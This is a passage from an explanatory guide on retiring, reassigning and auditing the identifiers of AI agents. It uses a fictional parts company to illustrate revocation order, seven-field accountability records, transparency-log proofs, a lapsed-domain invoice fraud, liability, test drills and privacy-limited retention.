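Tarn deals with linked accounts before it gives up the identifier because many websites send a code to the old number or mailbox before they close an account or change its settings. If Tarn gave up the number first, it couldn't receive those codes, and a stranger eventually could.

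Tarn also needs to revoke permissions while it still controls the identifier. Bryan gives an example from ENS's planned move to a new version, based on a test deployment. Once holders have moved a name across, they can no longer withdraw the endorsements they gave under the old system, but those endorsements stay in force. Endorsements with no expiry date would last indefinitely, so before the move holders should withdraw any they might regret.

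Withdrawing one permission may not be enough to exclude an agent. In ERC-8107, if the cooperative withdraws its endorsement of an agent, the agent can still get in through a wholesaler the cooperative trusts, so the cooperative must also record a separate denial. An endorsement the cooperative signed earlier but never submitted can also restore the trust, because anyone who has the signed copy can submit it. For an agent that may be compromised, Bryan therefore advises recording a denial first, then cancelling all outstanding signatures, and only then investigating. The denial applies to a name and not to the address behind it, so excluding an agent with two endorsed names takes two denials.

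A revocation record should include the reason as well as the date. GoDaddy's version of the Agent Name Service requires a reason with each revocation request, and the options listed in GoDaddy's *Revocation* include a compromised key, a change of affiliation and the end of operations. According to GoDaddy, the service then adds the certificate to a list of revoked certificates and flags the agent's registry entry. If Tarn closed the agent down, everything it signed before the revocation is still valid, but if a thief had the key, invoices from the weeks before the revocation are in doubt.

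The April draft's retirement steps also have a practical flaw. When an agent retires, the authority sends back a list of four domain records to delete, including the one that leads callers to the log. Anyone who looks up the agent afterwards may find no trace of it, instead of an entry marked as revoked. A retirement notice in the description file would show that the agent had been retired, for as long as Tarn keeps the domain.

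If a thief has taken over the agent's number or mailbox, the same order applies, but the third step is harder because the thief receives the codes. Tarn would have to ask each website's staff to freeze the account.

### How long to hold the identifier

Customers will still have the retired agent's number in their phones and its domain in their software. Holding the identifier gives them time to stop relying on it while nobody can misuse it.

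The hold should last at least as long as the longest-lasting credential or endorsement that names the identifier. For Tarn that might be 90 days, but its customers could need longer. A farm that buys parts once a year, just before harvest, won't contact the old number until the next summer, long after a 90-day hold that started in the autumn would have ended. Tarn should hold the number for at least a year, and extend the hold if customers are still using it.

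During the hold, the number and mailbox should send only a fixed reply with the new contact details. Tarn should also have somebody read what arrives. A login code or a renewal notice means Tarn missed an account in the third step, and Tarn can still close that account while it receives the codes.

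## Keeping records that name the party in control at the time

Even a long hold ends, and control sometimes changes without warning. When a customer later disputes an invoice, an investigator has to establish who controlled the identifier when the agent acted, and on whose authority it acted. A log that stores only the identifier isn't enough to establish either.

### What an entry has to contain

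An adequate entry has seven fields. The relying party should fill them in when it acts, because some of the facts may be impossible to find later.

| Field | What to store | Failure it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The number, address or name that the agent used | An investigator can't find the entry from a complaint |
| Holding-period counter | Which holder of that identifier this was | Blame or ratings pass from one holder to the next |
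| Key fingerprint | A short hash of the key that signed the message | The holder takes the blame for a hijacker who used a different key |
| Principal | The person or organisation bound to the key | The trail stops at the agent, and nobody owes the refund |
| Authority relied on | The credential or approval that allowed the action, with its expiry date | A new holder uses the old holder's permissions unnoticed |
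| Time | When the message arrived and when the relying party acted | A late complaint lands on the present holder |
| Result of the control check | What the relying party checked, and whether it passed, failed or got no answer | Nobody can tell whether the relying party looked before it paid |

No record field stops a thief from locking out the rightful holder. But if customers keep entries like these, a holder that has lost its own systems can use those entries to show when the key changed.

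Domains have no counter, so the customer's software has to store the nearest substitute, the creation date in the public registration record. That date doesn't change if a registrar auctions the name before releasing it, but the key fingerprint covers most of these cases because the auction's winner won't have the old holder's key.

The time has to come from the relying party's own clock, because someone who has copied Tarn's key can write any date into an invoice, including one before the theft. The customer should also save the public key itself, since a fingerprint alone is not enough to check an old signature.

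### Who writes the entries

An agent's own log is useful for finding faults, but it is weak evidence in a dispute with the agent's principal. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) therefore propose that every party record its own part. The user's side records what the user asked for and approved. The agent's side records the agent's actions and the authority it hands to other agents. The outside service records the request it received, whatever the agent reports having sent. A shared reference number links the entries.

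In one example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The request goes through the user's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent. Without linked entries from all three, the user can't tell which of them to ask for a refund.

Permission can change in the middle of a job, so the proposal also records each grant, narrowing, revocation and expiry in a separate entry. Reading these entries in order shows which permission was in force at any moment. In one of the draft's sample entries, an agent adds an event to a user's calendar at 10:00, and the entry lists permission to write to the calendar. In another, the user approves extending the permission from reading to writing at 10:02. An auditor who compared the two would find that the agent acted two minutes before it had write permission, which the first entry alone would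 not reveal. The mismatch is probably an accident, since the samples are only illustrations.

The samples would need more fields to identify the right holder after an identifier is reassigned. The approval names the user who gave it but not the agent that received it, and no entry has a holding-period counter. If somebody deleted "agent-42" and gave the name to another agent, the samples wouldn't distinguish the two. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe the field names as placeholders, so there is still time to add the missing fields.

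A small company can start keeping these records without an outside auditing service. Under one option in the draft, each agent keeps its own store and sends its entries to the other agent's store over their existing connection. If Tarn and its customer did this for every invoice, neither could secretly alter its copy, because the two copies would no longer match. They could still alter both copies together, so a regulator or insurer would want something stronger.

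### How a transparency log works

A transparency log makes it hard for anyone, including its operator, to change an entry later. The best-known kind records web certificates. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling note in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. Suppose a log has seven entries, and the fourth is Tarn's notice that its agent has stopped using its old domain.

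```
                  root
               /        \
          ABCD            EFG
         /    \          /   \
       AB      CD      EF     G
      /  \    /  \    /  \
     A    B  C    D  E    F
```

1. The operator hashes each entry, which gives A to G. D is the hash of Tarn's notice.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair. A and B give AB, and C and D give CD. G has no partner yet, so it moves up unchanged.
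3. It repeats this until one hash is left, the root. The root depends on every entry, so changing a single letter of Tarn's notice would change D, CD, ABCD and the root.
4. It signs the root and publishes it. According to transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, the signature commits the operator to that root, so it can't later deny having published it.

To prove that the notice is in the log, the operator sends the hashes C, AB and EFG. The customer hashes the notice to get D, then combines D with C to get CD, CD with AB to get ABCD, and ABCD with EFG. If the result equals the signed root, the notice is in the log. The customer doesn't have to see any other entry.

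A second kind of proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the customer saved the root, ABCD, in August, when the log had four entries. In January the operator sends one hash, EFG. The customer combines it with the saved root and gets the January root, which shows that the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order.

The proofs stay short because each further hash covers twice as many entries as the last. Proving that an entry is present in a log of a million entries takes at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A log of a billion entries needs at most 30. Proving that nothing has changed since an earlier root takes at most one more hash.

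### What a log can't show

The log shows that somebody submitted an entry, but not whether the entry is true. If a dishonest platform registers an agent under Tarn's name, the log will keep the false entry. Laurie and colleagues say that a certificate log likewise doesn't stop an authority from issuing a wrong certificate, but lets the people named in it find out. They will find out only if they look, so Tarn needs a person or software to search new entries for its name.

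A log also can't show which software was running without attestation, which is signed evidence about the machine and configuration that produced an entry. Kühlewind and Birkholz treat the two separately because attestation concerns whether a record is authentic, while the log concerns whether it existed as claimed. They suggest recording when attestation was unavailable, since an auditor may want to know.

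A proof that Tarn's registration is in the log, like a receipt from the Agent Name Service's log, doesn't rule out a later cancellation. The customer has to read everything added since, or rely on someone who does. A log also contains only what someone submitted. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the architecture offers no remedy if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude.

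A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log and show one to Tarn and the other to its customers. Each version would pass every check. Laurie and colleagues therefore say users must treat each log as a trusted third party, and they leave a fix to other work. One fix is for independent parties to compare the roots they receive and countersign them, so an operator would have to deceive all of them in the same way.

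### The lapsed domain, day by day

In late August, Tarn Parts moves its website and invoicing agent to a new domain and gives up the old one. It emails its customers about the move, but one of them doesn't update its purchasing agent.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 August | Tarn's agent sends an invoice for $2,150. The customer's purchasing agent checks the signature against the key on Tarn's domain and pays. |
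| 25 August | Tarn moves to its new domain. It submits a notice to a transparency log that its agent no longer uses the old one. |
| 1 September | The old domain's registration expires. |
| 8 October | The registrar takes the domain offline. The purchasing agent gets an error each time it fetches the description file. |
| 20 November | The registry releases the name, and a stranger registers it. |
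| 21 November | The stranger puts up a copy of Tarn's old description file with a new key and a new bank account, and begins to receive the domain's mail. |
| 25 November | The purchasing agent emails an order for $6,300 of parts to the old "orders" address. |
| 2 December | The stranger sends an invoice for $6,300, signed with the new key. |
| 3 December | The purchasing agent finds that the signature matches the key on the domain, and pays. |
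| 11 January | The parts haven't arrived. The customer phones Tarn, which has no record of the order. |

An identifier-only log at the customer's office has two entries for these payments, and each records an invoice from Tarn's old domain with a valid signature. An investigator who starts in January will think Tarn sent both. Rechecking the signatures could mislead the investigator further, because the domain's current key matches only the December invoice.

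Now suppose the customer's software wrote full entries and made the control check each time, but the customer was still testing the check and hadn't set it to block payments.

| Field | Entry for 12 August | Entry for 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Tarn's old domain | Tarn's old domain |
| Holding period | Registration created 4 March 2021 | Registration created 20 November |
| Key fingerprint | 7c1f… | e09b… |
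| Principal | Tarn Parts, from a binding it signed | None found |
| Authority relied on | Tarn's credential allowing the agent to send invoices | None presented |
| Time | 09:14 | 16:40 |
| Control check | Passed | Failed: new key, new registration date |

With these entries, the investigator can reach quite different conclusions.

| What the investigator asks | Identifier-only log | Full record |
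|---|---|---|
| Did the same party send both invoices? | Apparently | Probably not, since the registration and the key had both changed |
| Who controlled the domain on 3 December? | Whoever a lookup finds in January | Whoever registered it on 20 November, whose details the registrar has |
| Did Tarn authorise the second invoice? | Apparently, because the signature was valid | There is no sign that it did |
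| Did the customer take care? | It checked a signature | Its own check failed, and it paid anyway |

The full record doesn't identify the stranger, but it gives the investigator a date to take to the registrar and an account number, from the invoice, to take to the bank. It doesn't fully clear Tarn either, because Tarn could have let the name lapse, registered it again through a friend and made a new key. Only the registrar's and the bank's records could rule that out.

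Tarn's notice helps its case because Tarn can't have backdated it. The notice is in a log whose root the customer saved before the fraud. If Tarn had instead written a note in its own files saying that it left the domain in August, the customer could reasonably suspect that somebody added the note in January.

### From the record to someone who is liable

Naming a principal doesn't settle who pays. Arbel and colleagues, whose "thin identity" ties each AI action to a human principal, argue that judging whether a person was negligent requires first knowing which AI acted and who sent it. Even then, a court may find no human liable, or the liable person may be dead, abroad or unable to pay. In the false-invoice case, the customer might identify the stranger, recover nothing, and then seek payment from Tarn, arguing that a careful company would have kept the domain. The full record wouldn't settle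 that dispute, but with it both sides could at least agree on the facts.

People who might be liable also have a reason to keep poor records. Arbel and colleagues point out that everyone who makes or uses AI agents risks liability, and so would prefer their agents' actions to be hard to trace. For example, the customer's own entry here is the best evidence that it paid after a failed check. Contracts could correct this by making any party that can't produce its entry bear the loss.

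*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for an Australian government department, has a name for a trail that leads to an agent but not to anyone who answers for it: principal attribution failure. It lists three causes inside a single organisation:

- Several principals share one account, or the account belongs to nobody in particular.
- One agent serves many principals, and the logs don't say which of them each task was for.
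- The identity system doesn't properly link agents to the people accountable for them.

According to the framework, mature standards can already close all three gaps. A change of holder fits the third cause only loosely, because the lookup succeeds but returns the wrong principal's name. This error is harder to notice than a missing name, because a check that every agent has an owner wouldn't reveal it. The link between agent and owner also needs dates.

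Between organisations, the framework calls for a shared identity system, a log that nobody can secretly alter, and a signature from each participant on the record of its own agents' actions. Under the framework, a signature commits the participant to the record's accuracy but doesn't prove that the action happened. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to issue identities to every agent, and an agent that someone runs on their own computer may have no identity. Relying parties will often have to write "none found" in the principal field, and they need a policy on what such an agent may do.

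Standards for these records are at an early stage. In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) compared five protocols that agents use to find and talk to each other, call tools or build a reputation. None fully defined a tamper-evident log from which someone could reconstruct a decision. They rated two as partial, including ERC-8004, whose ledger is hard to alter but has no entries designed for reconstructing decisions, and found nothing that qualified in the other three. Their test is demanding because it concerns groups of agents making decisions together, and a scheme could fail it and still show who sent an invoice. But even for that purpose, adopting one of these protocols doesn't produce the seven fields.

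The IETF took up the subject at its San Francisco meeting of 14–20 November 2026, in an exploratory session called AUDIT. An earlier request for the session, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), had been unsuccessful in July. The agenda covered the difference between logging and auditing, three uses (by individuals, by companies that let agents set up cloud services, and for audio and text conversations) and a draft charter for a working group. It excluded presentations of draft solutions, so anyone choosing a scheme now shouldn't wait for a finished standard.

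Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, a post about the meeting, suggests that liability may be the most compelling reason to identify an agent. She also describes a discussion in another session about how existing login standards confuse a piece of software with one running copy of it. A record that names only the software can't distinguish Tarn's forty invoicing copies from one another or from the copies that other companies run.

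### Five drills

The best way to judge a scheme is to change who controls a test identifier and see what happens. The tester needs two invented companies, a test agent for each, and a relying party that holds some permissions and a little test money.

| Drill | What the tester does | The scheme passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse | Releases the first company's identifier and gives it to the second, which copies the old description file and asks for a payment | The relying party refuses to pay, and the records name the first company up to the release, nobody in the gap, and the second company afterwards |
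| Hijack | Copies the agent's key to another machine, signs ten invoices with it, then reports the theft | Relying parties stop accepting the key within the exposure window that the scheme promises, and the records separate the ten invoices from the genuine ones |
| Sale | Transfers the agent to the second company | Old permissions fail until the customer renews them, old ratings stay with the seller, and a complaint about an earlier action leads to the seller |
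| Re-created name | Deletes an agent, creates another with the same name, then restarts a copy of the old one | Neither agent can use the old permissions, and every entry belongs clearly to one of them |
| Merger | Merges the first company into the second and closes it | An old invoice leads to the first company and on to its successor, and nobody has rewritten the old entry |

The hijack drill is the hardest, since a copied key produces signatures identical to the agent's. The company can tell the invoices apart only if it keeps a list of everything its agent really signed. The thief's ten invoices will be missing from that list. The company has to keep the list on a different machine and under a different key, because a thief who could add to it would pass as the agent.

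For a domain, the tester can simulate a lapse instead of waiting 80 days for a real one by pointing the test domain at the second company's server and giving the relying party's software a registration record with a new creation date. This tests how the software responds, but not whether anyone would have fetched the new record in time.

Someone who didn't run the drill should investigate, starting with only an identifier and a time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a similar exercise in which human reviewers reconstruct finished jobs while the organisation measures their accuracy and how long they take. If the investigator needs help from the engineer who built the scheme, the records aren't good enough.

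Each drill also needs a legitimate counterpart, such as a routine key change, a late renewal or a customer with a new phone, because a scheme that refuses everything would pass the first part of the lapse drill and still be useless. Even thirty passes in a row are compatible with a scheme that fails about one time in ten, so it makes sense to automate the drills and repeat them after every software change.

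### How long to keep holder histories, and who may read them

A holder history should last as long as anyone can bring a claim about the holder's actions, which varies by country. A claim over a sale of goods usually expires after four years in the United States, and an ordinary contract claim after six in England. The FCC requires phone companies to keep records of SIM-change requests for only three years, so a company could face a lawsuit over a text after its carrier had deleted the proof that someone else sent it. Tarn should ask its carrier for a copy of these records as soon as it discovers a hijack.

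The countdown to deleting an entry should start when the holding period ends. If Tarn used a number for seven years and the register deleted entries six years after creating them, it would delete the record of when Tarn took the number while Tarn was still using it. The register should keep the counter and the dates of each holding period permanently, even after it deletes the names.

Entries can't be deleted from a log that nobody can alter, so the usual answer is to put only a hash in the public log and keep the readable entry elsewhere, where its keeper can delete it. Kühlewind and Birkholz want future standards to allow this for conversations. A hash of a phone number alone protects very little, because there are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers and an ordinary graphics card can hash all of them in under a minute to find the match. The keeper should add a long random value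 to each entry before hashing it, and delete that value along with the entry. The log will still show that somebody recorded something at a certain time.

Who may read the records matters more when they name people than when they name companies. Tarn's name is already on its invoices and in the company register, so publishing that it held a certain domain does it little harm. Flanagan describes a person whose agent looks for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No company in that transaction needs all of those facts, but someone could assemble them from linked records. A public list of past holders would be dangerous for someone who changed phone numbers to escape an abuser.

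Different readers therefore need different answers:

| Reader | What they may learn |
|---|---|
| Anyone | Whether control has changed since a date they supply, as in the FCC's database |
| A relying party with a past transaction | Which holding period covered that transaction, and the principal's name if it is a company |
| An investigator with a court order or a documented complaint | The name of a private person who held the identifier at one stated time |
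| The holder | Their own entries, and who has looked at them |

The third row should cover one moment at a time, because a complaint about a text sent on 10 May doesn't justify looking up who held the number in 2022. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest either encrypting the reference number that links entries, so that only a chosen auditor can read it, or giving each service a different one, as with pairwise identifiers. Either way, the investigation depends on whoever can still connect the entries. If that is the agent platform, it has to keep the data that connects them for as long as the records themselves, and the contract should say who takes over that data if the platform closes.
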